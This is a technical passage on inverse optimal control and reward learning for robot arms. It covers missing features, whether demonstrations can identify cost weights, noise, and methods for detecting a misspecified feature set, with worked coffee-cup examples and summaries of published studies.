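Haug and colleagues assume a finite number of states, a discount on later rewards, and a true reward that is linear in the teacher's features. The three-step derivation uses only the linearity assumption, so it applies to the coffee task if the true cost is w*·Φ(τ) and Δ is the difference in average Φ.

The bound on approximate matches is useful only if D is finite, which the finite set of states and the discount ensure. If an arm has no torque limits, its squared torque can be arbitrarily large, which makes D infinite. Limits on torque, speed and duration keep D finite for features such as effort and closeness.

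The linear assumption still allows nonlinear preferences, because the teacher's features can include nonlinear terms. For the person who prefers 40 cm, those features would be d and d². A learner that has only d then has a teaching risk of 0.78, even though it could calculate d² from d. Teaching risk can come from features with the wrong shape as well as from missing information, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the robot needs another sensor.

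Some theoretical results, such as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, assume that the features can express the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its results to learners that consider only some reward functions, but it assumes that these include the true one. Neither applies to a robot whose features contain no information about a person it should avoid.

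### When the best movement looks like a mistake

A missing feature can make a perfect demonstrator look careless. Suppose the only features are effort and closeness to the person, and the arm's achievable combinations of the two fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). If the true weights are 0.6 on effort and 0.8 on closeness, the best combination is 1.4 units of effort and 1.2 of closeness.

A learner that measures only effort records the person's choice as 1.4, when the arm could have achieved anything from 1 to 3. If less effort is better, she should have chosen 1, and if more is better, she should have chosen 3. Only a weight of zero on effort makes 1.4 a best choice, and that weight makes every choice equally good.

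Haug and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable average features has an interior and a smooth boundary, as the disc does. The truly optimal policy is then suboptimal under every reward the learner can form, except one that rates all policies equally. This is because each point on a smooth boundary is optimal for only one direction of the weights, and the learner can't form those weights if part of that direction is hidden.

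The result can fail if the boundary has corners. Suppose effort and closeness can each range from 1 to 3, so the achievable combinations fill a square. The best combination is the corner (1, 1), which also has the lowest possible effort. The person now looks optimal, but the learner still can't distinguish her choice from one with an effort of 1 and a closeness of 3. That choice has a true cost of 3.0, compared with 1.4 for hers.

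Problems with a finite number of states always produce sets with flat sides and corners, so the smoothness condition doesn't strictly hold in Haug and colleagues' setting. The condition is more natural for continuous movements, where an arm can often trade a little effort for a little more distance.

They also limit how suboptimal the best policy can look. For at least one reward that the learner can form, with weights of length 1, the shortfall is at most

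D‖A‖ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. In the disc example, D is 2 and ‖A‖ is 1. With a risk of 0.8, the limit is 2.7, which is more than the full range of effort values. The actual shortfall is only 0.4. With a risk of 0.1, the limit falls to 0.2. The limit therefore guarantees that the best policy looks nearly optimal only when the risk is low.

*Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions for Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a feature set against a recorded movement by measuring the distance from the recording to the nearest movement that some choice of non-negative weights would make optimal. In the earlier hinge example, the weights could produce clearances of up to 30 cm, so someone who passes at 50 cm is 20 cm beyond the largest clearance the features can explain.

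The exact distance is usually hard to find, so a lower bound is calculated instead. If this bound is larger than the acceptable error, no weights will work. In a small artificial problem with five quadratic cost terms and 100 noisy data points, the average distance was 4.09 and the average lower bound was 3.78.

An older method, which looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, chose solutions 6.98 away on average. A poor fit from such a method can therefore make the features look less adequate than they are. But the lower bound has so far been practical only for simple cost terms, and the examples used no human data.

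A small distance also doesn't show that the feature set is complete. In the mirror-image example, the path on the left can be optimal for effort, tilt and distance from the laptop. The test would then accept these features even though none of them represents the person.

### Correlated features as substitutes

A missing feature may do little harm if another feature varies with it. If the person always sits at the laptop, a robot that keeps away from the laptop also keeps away from her. The teaching risk doesn't change, because her preferences haven't changed. But Δ is small, because a robot that matches how close her demonstrations come to the laptop also roughly matches how close they come to her.

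This works only if the relationship holds in new scenes and for every movement the planner considers. Suppose the true weights are 1 on closeness to the laptop and 2 on closeness to the person, and the two values are equal in every demonstration. A learner with only the laptop feature can put a weight of 3 on it and get every cost right. Then the person moves to the other end of the table:

| Path | Closeness to laptop | Closeness to person | True cost | Learned cost |
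|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the laptop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Near the person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The robot now chooses the path near the person, which has the higher true cost.

New objects cause similar failures. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wants to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. It could then carry coffee over a phone, or make a pointless detour around a laptop while carrying an empty box.

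Amin and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, in which the learned reward is right for familiar objects but unpredictable for new ones. For example, a robot that has correctly learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class may give an arbitrary value to modelling clay.

More data helps only if it separates the correlated features. In another of Ngui and colleagues' tests, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When the training data consisted of corrections to the robot's movement, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had originally stood. When the data came from moving the laptop while the robot's motion stayed the same, one model learned a feature close to the true one. The network that had failed to distinguish open cups from closed ones also failed here.

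Optimisation can break the relationship even when the scene stays the same, because the planner may produce movements unlike any in the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. Most of the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. Although the reward network had the information it needed, it learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It predicted 97.6% of the test comparisons correctly, but the robot sometimes moved the spoon behind the person's head.

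In a separate test, removing the food's position from the inputs cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The network had put too much weight on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and on joint angles and actions that had no effect on the true reward. With the true reward and the same limited inputs, the robot succeeded 99% of the time, so it needed the food's position to learn the right reward but not to feed someone.

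Substitution is especially risky when improving one feature makes another worse. Suppose the robot has to carry the cup through a 60 cm gap between the laptop and the person. Moving the cup a centimetre farther from the laptop brings it a centimetre closer to her. If the cost keeps falling as the cup gets farther from the laptop, the robot will carry the cup right up against her, even if every demonstration went through the middle.

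Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the things a person values compete for limited resources, and that the robot's objective always rewards having more of some of them but leaves out the rest. If the optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could improve its score by giving up a little more of it.

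The 30 cm hinge is flat beyond its radius, so it doesn't meet these conditions. The robot therefore has no incentive to move closer to the person than the midpoint of the 60 cm gap.

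## When demonstrations do not determine the weights

Even if the designer has chosen the right features, the demonstrations may not contain enough information to determine the weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same movement when the laptop is in one place but different movements once it has moved.

### Counting equations

Let z be a list of numbers that the demonstrator can vary freely, such as how far the path swings out and how high it rises. If the movement minimises the cost and no constraint is holding it in place, a small change in any of these numbers leaves the cost the same to first order. Since the cost is a weighted sum, this means that the weighted feature gradients sum to zero:

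w_1∇Φ_1(z*) + … + w_K∇Φ_K(z*) = 0

(This is the KKT condition without the constraint terms.)

Put the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G. The condition becomes Gw = 0, with one equation for each number in z. The rank of G is the number of independent equations, and it determines how many weights fit:

- If the rank is K, only zero weights satisfy the condition, so these features can't explain the movement. Noise can cause this, and so can a missing feature.
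- If the rank is K − 1, the weights are unique up to scale. A perfect demonstration can't do better, because doubling every weight never changes the best movement.
- If the rank is lower, a whole family of weights fits.

For example, take two trajectory parameters and three features with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −3). The equations are

w_1 − 2w_3 = 0

w_2 − 3w_3 = 0

so the weights must be proportional to (2, 3, 1).

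Now suppose the gradients are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). They give only one equation, w_1 + 2w_2 − 2w_3 = 0, which is satisfied by weights of (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 1). If the features are squared acceleration, mechanical energy and closeness to the laptop, the person has accepted more acceleration and more energy in return for more distance. We can't tell from the demonstration whether she minds the acceleration, the energy or both.

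Repeating the demonstration gives the same equation, but changing the conditions can help. Suppose she carries a heavier load that doubles the energy of every path, so the energy gradient becomes (4, 0). If she keeps to the same path, w_1 + 4w_2 − 2w_3 = 0 must also hold. Subtracting the two equations gives w_2 = 0, so the weights are (2, 0, 1). Someone with weights of (0, 1, 1) would have swung out less with the heavier load.

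Requiring non-negative weights shrinks the family but rarely leaves a single answer. If the true weights are all positive, nearby weights in the family are positive too.

Imperfect demonstrations can provide more information about the weights under the maximum entropy model, because it uses deviations from the best path as evidence. The log-likelihood is flat along a direction a in weight space only if a·Φ(τ) is the same for every possible trajectory τ. Acceleration and energy can have parallel gradients at one path without rising together everywhere, so many slightly different demonstrations could distinguish their effects. But this relies on the person's errors following the model's exponential formula.

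### Terms that cancel

For some features, no number of demonstrations between the same endpoints is enough. Suppose a feature adds h(x_{t+1}) − h(x_t) at each step, where h is any function of the state. Over the whole movement, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*:

[h(x_1) − h(x_0)] + [h(x_2) − h(x_1)] + … + [h(x_T) − h(x_{T−1})] = h(x_T) − h(x_0)

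If every trajectory has the same start and end, a feature that depends only on those endpoints adds the same amount to the cost of each one. Its gradient is zero, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well. In the maximum entropy model, the factor it contributes to exp(−w·Φ(τ)) also appears in the normalizer Z(w), and the two cancel.

A designer could easily include such a term by accident, for instance by rewarding progress towards the goal at each step. If the cup starts 80 cm from its target, the progress adds up to 80 cm on every path that reaches the target, however long the detour. Similarly, the net work of a frictionless arm depends only on the arm's initial and final states.

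If the endpoint is free, h(x_T) can vary and the telescoping term acts as a final-state cost. If the endpoints are fixed, two features that differ only by a telescoping term have identical gradients, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights.

### The recovery matrix

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, apply the rank test to a segment of a movement. They treat the segment's effect on everything after it as an extra unknown, as in their method for multiphase movements.

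In a small example, a hand moves along a line towards a target. Its distance from the target is 4 cm, then 2 cm, then 1 cm when the recording stops. The features are the squared distance from the target after each step, with weight q, and the squared length of each step, with weight r.

The first step is −2 cm. Adding a small amount to it shifts all later positions by the same amount. Per unit of change, the squared distances rise by 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, and the squared step length changes by −4. Call the unknown effect on later costs λ. For an optimal movement these must balance:

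6q − 4r + λ = 0

Doing the same for the second step, which is −1 cm, gives

2q − 2r + λ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other removes λ and leaves 4q = 2r, so the weight on step length is twice the weight on distance. The coefficients of the two equations, (6, −4, 1) and (2, −2, 1), are the rows of the *recovery matrix*.

With K features, n state variables and m controls, the matrix has K + n columns and gains m rows with each time step. If its rank is K + n − 1, the segment determines the weights up to scale. That takes at least (K + n − 1)/m steps, which is two in the example. More steps normally can't lower the rank, so the algorithm extends the segment until the rank is high enough. Some data never raise the rank enough, however long the recording, such as a hand resting at its target, which produces the row (0, 0, 1) at every step.

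Jin and colleagues assume that the candidate features include the true ones, and point out that a long list of candidates makes this more likely. But a long list also makes it more likely that several combinations of features explain the same movement, in which case the rank never reaches K + n − 1.

With noisy data, usually no weights satisfy the equations exactly, so the computed rank is too high to be useful. Jin and colleagues instead compare the matrix's two smallest singular values. The smallest measures how far the best solution is from satisfying the equations, and the second smallest measures the same for the best independent alternative. The algorithm stops when the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest.

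They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm, with a one-second movement divided into 2,000 time steps. The true weights on the squared torques at the two joints were 0.6 and 0.4. The results are averages over nearly all possible starting points for the segment.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Time steps needed | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.17% |
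| 0.001 | 289 | 0.10% |

Without noise, three steps could be enough. As noise increases, the stopping rule requires longer segments, which keeps the error from growing. Adding four irrelevant features, the cubes and fourth powers of the torques, raised the number of steps from 101 to 414 and the error from 0.17% to 0.32%.

In a simpler linear system, the method found the right weights after about 20 steps wherever the recording began. Methods that did not account for the later effect could return badly wrong weights until the recording reached the end of the movement. For example, they returned (0.02, −0.38, 0.92) when the true weights were (0.51, 0.85, 0.17).

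These are good results, but the tests were fairly easy. The arm's dynamics were known exactly, and squared torques at two different joints are much easier to distinguish than, say, joint velocity and joint jerk.

### Noisy recordings

The hand example also shows how noise affects the weights. If the 2 cm reading comes out as 2.1 cm, the calculated ratio of r to q rises from 2 to 2.6, and if it comes out as 1.9 cm, the ratio falls to 1.6. A 1 mm error has this much effect because the calculation depends on the small difference between two successive steps.

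More recordings don't necessarily fix this. After subtracting the two equations and halving the result, the amount by which a recording violates the optimality condition is

(q + 2r)x_1 − r x_0 − r x_2

Independent errors with standard deviation σ in the three positions add σ²[(q + 2r)² + 2r²] to the average squared violation. If the weights must sum to 1, this term is smaller when r is smaller, so an algorithm that minimises the violation will put too little weight on step length. With errors of 0.5 cm and an unlimited number of recordings, it would give a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2. According to Bečanović and colleagues, others have proved that this inconsistency is a general problem when methods of this kind use noisy data.

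Berret and colleagues instead used a nested search, which looks for the weights whose optimal movement is closest to the recordings. With enough recordings, the average readings approach 4, 2 and 1, and only a ratio of 2 fits them exactly. The search is slow because every guess at the weights requires a new plan.

Bečanović and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the weights and the planned movement at the same time. The planned movement has to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly but only has to be close to the recording. On their simulated two-jointed arm, this method took an average of 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for the nested search.

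They added 0.1 to 10 degrees of noise to the joint angles. The error in the recovered movement rose in proportion to the noise, and only a few noise levels caused large errors in the weights. They cite earlier tests in which minimising the violation led to large errors in both the weights and the movement with only 0.1 degrees of noise.

Refitting the movement handles noise better than ambiguity. The wrong weights that produced matching movements, mentioned earlier in the discussion of correlated features, came from these same simulations. Bečanović and colleagues used only one recording per fit and suggest using several. Their method also leaves out motor limits, and in harder problems it could settle on a movement that satisfies the conditions without being a minimum.

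### What the guarantees assume

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, prove consistency for a method that minimises the violation of the optimality conditions. This doesn't contradict the hand example, because their noise randomly disturbs the system itself. The demonstrator responds to the disturbed state, and the recording contains that state without error.

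Any cost that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal is a correct solution to the inverse problem. The estimate approaches the true weights only if those weights are unique up to scale, and Wang and colleagues leave the question of when this holds to future research. In their example, a demonstrator never applies any control, which is optimal whether the cost is the square of the control or its fourth power.

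*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to measurement errors. If a position reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the average of its square is 0.25 cm² too high. The method uses the known distribution of the errors to correct such averages before fitting the weights.

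*Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* fixes the weight on effort, which sets the scale for the other weights. If the best movement responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and every such change alters the recorded data to first order, then no other weights close to the true ones produce the same movement.

Noise affects the estimated weights less when changes in the weights have a larger effect on the movement. Suppose the squared mismatch between the movement for weights w and the true movement is at least γ‖w − w*‖² near the true weights w*. Then noise of size δ changes a nearby estimate by at most a constant times δ/γ. If some change in the weights barely affects the movement, γ is small, and a little noise can change the estimate a lot. Control limits can make this worse. A motor already running at full power may stay there when the weights change,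 so that part of the movement gives little information about them.

The three results rest on different assumptions:

| Analysis | System and cost | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Known dynamics with random disturbances, known features, and an endless task in which later costs count for less | Exact recordings that start from all parts of the state space |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | The same, but the dynamics can also be free of disturbances | Noisy recordings with a known error distribution, long enough to cover every state that matters |
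| *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* | Linear dynamics, convex features, non-negative weights, limits on each control and a fixed effort term | Recordings with a small error |

None of them covers the coffee task well. A jointed arm has nonlinear dynamics, and a clearance penalty isn't convex because it is highest at the laptop and decreases with distance in every direction. The two consistency results allow for both, but they assume a task that never ends. Their method also approximates unknown functions of the state and control with polynomials. For an arm with 14 state variables and seven controls, a polynomial of degree 4 has 12,650 coefficients, and one of degree 6 has 296,010.

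### Asking about neglected features

A robot can ask for more informative demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time, even though she cares about the laptop.

They model this by giving each feature an attention coefficient, β_k. In cost form:

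p(τ) ∝ exp(−Σ_k β_k w_k Φ_k(τ))

Only the product of the attention β_k and the weight w_k affects the probabilities, so a weight of 4 with an attention of 0.5 gives the same probabilities as a weight of 1 with an attention of 2. If the attention is zero, every value of the weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method works as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
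2. Compare this with simulated movements, some of which optimise the feature and some of which ignore it. A feature that varies about as much as in the movements that ignore it is probably underspecified.
3. Find the most probable set of underspecified features. A language model first removes any that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
4. Tell the person which features are unclear, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for more demonstrations.
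5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations. The underspecified features get low attention coefficients in the original demonstrations and high ones in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse.

In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a coffee cup, and the features were the four described earlier (laptop, person, height and tilt). Each test began with ten demonstrations that left out one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. When one feature was left out, the method did better than asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases, and nearly as well as a version given the right feature to ask about. When two were left out, it still did better than random requests, but by varying amounts. When height was left out, the learned reward was already good at the start, because movements that did well on the other three features also happened to stay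 low.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. In each of three conditions, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from the person and distance from the laptop. The scores measure how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the movements that the learned reward favoured, as a share of the full range of rewards.

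| What people received before demonstrating | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A demonstration of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The improvement is only about 2% of the range, but the other two conditions made the learned reward slightly worse. Asking for more demonstrations without saying what they should clarify therefore did not help. The study didn't test whether the robot could detect the neglected feature, because the explanation always named the right one. In the main comparison, only the explanation condition used the attention coefficients, so the result combines the effects of the explanation and the new fitting method.

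The premise that variation signals a lack of attention is weaker. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can also vary because the person doesn't care about it. It can even vary when she cares and is paying full attention. In the earlier hinge example, a person with a weight of 0.4 on closeness passes the laptop at 20 cm. If a different starting point doubles the effort of moving outwards, the best clearance falls to 10 cm, even though her preference and attention haven't changed. The simulated movements partly allow for this, since they cover many starting points and goals.

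The reverse mistake is also possible. A feature may hardly vary because the task leaves it little room to vary, and the method would then treat it as well specified.

Asking the person is a sensible way to distinguish indifference from inattention, but Merker and colleagues didn't test this. They told the participants about all four goals at the start and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to any of them. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might ignore the robot's request and pass the laptop at varying distances as before, and the fitted weight should then stay near zero. But she might also keep the cup well away from the laptop because the robot mentioned it. The method would then learn a preference she doesn't have, because it assumes high attention to that feature in the new demonstrations.

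## Detecting that a feature is missing

A learner with incomplete features still produces weights, fitting the person's behaviour with the features it has. Teaching risk measures how much the missing features could matter, but calculating it requires the true weights, so a robot needs another way to detect that a feature is missing.

Physical corrections show the problem most clearly. When a person pushes the arm during a movement, the robot bends its planned path, τ_r, in the direction of the push to get a corrected path, τ_c. A common rule then updates the weights:

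w_new = w − α[Φ(τ_c) − Φ(τ_r)]

Here α is the step size. If the corrected path has less of a feature, the feature's weight rises, on the assumption that the person pushed to reduce that feature.

The update rule comes from the maximum entropy model. Approximating Z(w) with the planned path alone gives the corrected path a log-probability of −w·[Φ(τ_c) − Φ(τ_r)]. The update follows from subtracting ‖w_new − w‖²/2α, a penalty for moving far from the current weights, and setting the gradient to zero.

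Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its tilt. The person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, and the push also lowers the robot's hand, which reduces the table-distance feature by 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on that feature rises by 0.2, although the person doesn't care about the distance from the table. The robot now carries the cup lower and still tilts it. If she pushes the hand back up by the same amount, the weight falls by 0.2, returning to its original value.

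*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A person pushes a robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for her body, so it learns to move closer to the table.

Adding features doesn't remove the ambiguity. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They cite earlier work in which updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning. This method wouldn't help with the tilted cup if table distance is the only known feature that changed.

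### Confidence as an extra unknown

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot should also estimate how well any weights explain what the person did. They add a confidence β to the maximum entropy model:

p(τ | w, β) = exp(−β w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w, β)

The weights are restricted to length 1, so β sets their overall scale. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and at high β only nearly optimal trajectories are likely.

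The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over weights and confidence, called its belief, b(w, β). After each demonstration it applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(w, β) ∝ p(τ | w, β) b(w, β)

For example, suppose the arm can take only two paths. The person chooses the one that takes more effort, runs higher above the table and passes closer to the laptop, because it keeps the cup away from her face. If the robot has no feature for her face, this path has a higher cost under every choice of non-negative weights. If the difference is 2 units, the path's probability is 0.25% at β = 3, 12% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0, so the robot's belief shifts towards zero confidence. At zero confidence, all weights give the path the same probability, so the demonstration barely changes the belief about the weights.

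If some weights instead gave her path a cost 2 units lower, the path's probability under them would be 99.75% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 1. The belief would shift towards those weights and high confidence.

To make the calculation manageable, Bobu and colleagues used 19 weight vectors and nine confidence levels from 0.01 to 100. They approximated Z with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for randomly chosen weights.

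A robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, ask the person to teach it the missing feature, or ignore the input and carry on. The attention coefficients of Merker and colleagues can't replace this kind of check, because they give a separate confidence to each known feature. They can reveal a neglected feature only if it is already on the robot's list.

### Tests with demonstrations

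Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. Only the instructions varied; the robot always had the same three features: squared velocity, distance from the table, and closeness to the laptop.

When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 still gave the right weights, but with a confidence of about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

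When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a task the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for all weights. Combining the 12 demonstrations lowered confidence further.

The method failed when people repeated the body-avoidance task from a different place beside the arm, with the arm's start and end points unchanged. Some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also kept well clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other demonstrations took a short path past the laptop, and these gave low confidence. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, confidence stayed low, though it was somewhat higher for avoiding the laptop than for other explanations. If everyone had taken the wider path, the robot would have had no sign that a feature was missing.

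Confidence can also be low when the robot has the feature. In a fourth test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The feature added up the distance at every step, so the best path drops straight to the tabletop and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all 12 together did. The unclear result looks like a useful warning about the feature's formula, since people evidently understood "close to the table" differently from the designer. But a low confidence value doesn't show whether the feature is badly formulated, the feature is missing, or the demonstration was clumsy.

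### Smaller updates for unexplained corrections

Updating a full belief takes too long while the arm is moving. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of control inputs (seven for this arm), and λ is a weight on the person's effort. With λ = 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives a confidence of 3.5 if the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, and 0.5 if it has a squared size of 3.

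Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, which is close to the most efficient way to lower it. If she wants the cup upright instead, she will put most of her effort into turning it. That may also lower the hand, but a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so confidence that she wanted the cup closer to the table is low.

The robot then scales the standard update by a factor s between 0 and 1:

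w_new = w − α s [Φ(τ_c) − Φ(τ_r)]

s = P₁L₁ / (P₁L₁ + P₀L₀)

P₁ is the probability, given β, that the person meant to correct a known feature, and P₀ is the probability that she didn't. L₁ and L₀ measure how well each possibility accounts for the change in the features. L₁ is exp(−w_new·[Φ(τ_c) − Φ(τ_r)]), while L₀ is a Gaussian centred on no change. The factor s is therefore the robot's estimate of the probability that a known feature explains the push, made after the push. If s is 0.1 in the example of the tilted cup, the table weight rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2. If s is 1, the formula reduces to the standard rule.

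The probabilities P₁ and P₀ have to come from data. Twelve more people each corrected a robot arm as it moved, with instructions to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the cup's orientation. Bobu and colleagues then calculated β as if the robot's model included only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the model lacked that feature, the features it did include still changed noticeably, so the robot would have learned something false under the standard rule.

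In the main user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only half the tasks. Each participant tried both update rules without knowing how they worked.

| Scaled update compared with standard update | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the robot's feature values and the desired ones | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller (p = 0.001) |
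| Total distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046). But there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense because a smaller update prevents new mistakes but doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

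The study's conditions favoured the method, because participants first watched the path they were supposed to teach and didn't have to work out a preference of their own. The method also depends on calibration. If the Gaussian in L₀ is much too wide or much too narrow, s approaches 1 and the robot learns from every correction. To set the width properly, the designer needs example corrections whose intended meaning is known.

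### Distance to the nearest optimal movement

A designer can also check a feature set against recordings before a robot uses it, with the distance test by Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) described earlier. For a recorded movement, τ*, the problem to solve is:

minimise ‖τ* − τ‖² over all τ that are optimal for some w

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. If the features are convex, a linear program can provide a quicker first check of whether any weights make the recording exactly optimal, because the optimality conditions are linear in the weights. If none do, the distance measures how badly the features fail to explain the recording.

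For example, suppose a person is choosing where to put the cup down. One feature is the cup's squared distance from a point A on the table, and the other is its squared distance from a point B, 40 cm to the right of A. Every choice of weights puts the best spot on the line between A and B. If the person puts the cup 10 cm to the right of A and 30 cm behind the line, the nearest spot that any weights can make optimal is 30 cm away. With careful measurements, an error this large is good evidence that something else matters to her.

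When features have different curvatures, the optimal movements form a curved set, and a search for the one nearest to the observed movement can stop at one that is farther away. The distance to any optimal movement the search finds is still an upper limit on the minimum distance. To get a lower limit, Bečanović and colleagues replace each product of a weight and a position with a separate variable. This makes the problem convex but also allows some combinations that no weights could produce, so the result is at most the true minimum.

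### Why a small violation can mislead

Inverse KKT learning and similar methods avoid planning by measuring how much the recording violates the optimality conditions. The size of this violation, called the *residual*, takes little time to compute. A small residual does not guarantee that the features are adequate, because it measures the slope of the cost at the recording, which can be very different from the recording's distance to the best movement.

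In the cup example, the weights for the nearest optimal spot are 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. With distances in metres, the residual is a slope of 0.6. If the designer divides both features by 100, the residual falls to 0.006, but the cup is still 30 cm from the nearest optimal spot.

Dividing only B's feature by 100 is worse. That feature is now nearly flat, so the smallest residual comes from putting all the weight on it. The residual is 0.0085, but a robot using these weights puts the cup at B, 42 cm from where the person put it. The weights for the nearest spot are 0.03 and 0.97, and their residual is 0.023, almost three times as large. Minimising the residual would therefore rule out the better weights.

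This bias toward flat costs may help explain why a residual method produced solutions much farther from the recordings than necessary in artificial tests by Bečanović and colleagues. They warn that what counts as a good residual varies widely between problems.

A residual can even be zero when the movement is far from optimal. The earlier cost combined an effort of d² with a Gaussian laptop penalty, exp(−20d²). With a weight of 7.4 on the penalty, the best path passes 50 cm from the laptop's centre and has a cost of 0.30. A path over the centre has a cost of 7.4, but its residual is zero because both terms have zero slope there. The optimality conditions guarantee a minimum only under further assumptions, such as a convex cost.

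Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, examine when the weights that minimise the residual also minimise the trajectory error. They first simulated a mass on a line, with a true cost of squared force, position and velocity. With all three features, the same weights minimised both errors, and moderate noise in the recording made little difference. When they removed the position feature, the weights that minimised the residual were clearly different from those that minimised the trajectory error, and the two resulting position curves didn't follow similar trends.

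Karg and colleagues next simulated two robots crossing each other's paths. Each robot had its own cost function, with terms for effort, distance from its target and closeness to the other robot. They generated the paths from known weights on these same features. To score the trajectory error, they divided each variable's error by that variable's largest recorded value, then added up the results across all variables and over time.

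| Weights allowed | Smallest residual | Resulting trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| No lower limits on the final-position weights | 0.0000001 | 2,800 |
| Final-position weights of at least 500 | 0.0028 | 12.6 |

The much smaller residual came with a trajectory error more than 200 times as large. This happened because rewriting the final-state costs as running costs broke the convexity assumption, so satisfying the conditions no longer guaranteed an optimal movement.

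The last test used 26 trials in which pairs of people steered the simulated robots with game controllers. In 19 trials, Karg and colleagues couldn't compute any trajectory from the weights with the smallest residual. The residual was also a poor guide to which trials the model could explain. Of the ten trials they list in detail, the one with the lowest residual had the second-highest trajectory error, even with the best weights a direct search could find.

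The direct search did expose the model's weakness. Its errors were at least 250, compared with about 13 for data the model had generated. People's speed had several peaks, as if they were steering towards a series of intermediate points, and no feature represented those points. Even so, the predicted positions were often close to the real ones, so the model might be good enough for planning around people. Each search took over an hour on average, while the residual method took about half a second. Karg and colleagues therefore suggest checking the features with the direct search first, and using the residual method to fit weights only after the features have passed.

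A large residual is also ambiguous: it can come from a missing feature or from noise, since noise alone can leave the optimality conditions without a solution, as Rickenbach and colleagues note. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* studies this problem using the singular values of the optimality conditions at different noise levels, in simulations where the true weights are known.

### Adding an unknown term to the true cost

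Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, tested what happens when the true cost contains a term that the learner doesn't know about:

∫ [w·φ(x, u) + d·ρ(x, u)] dt

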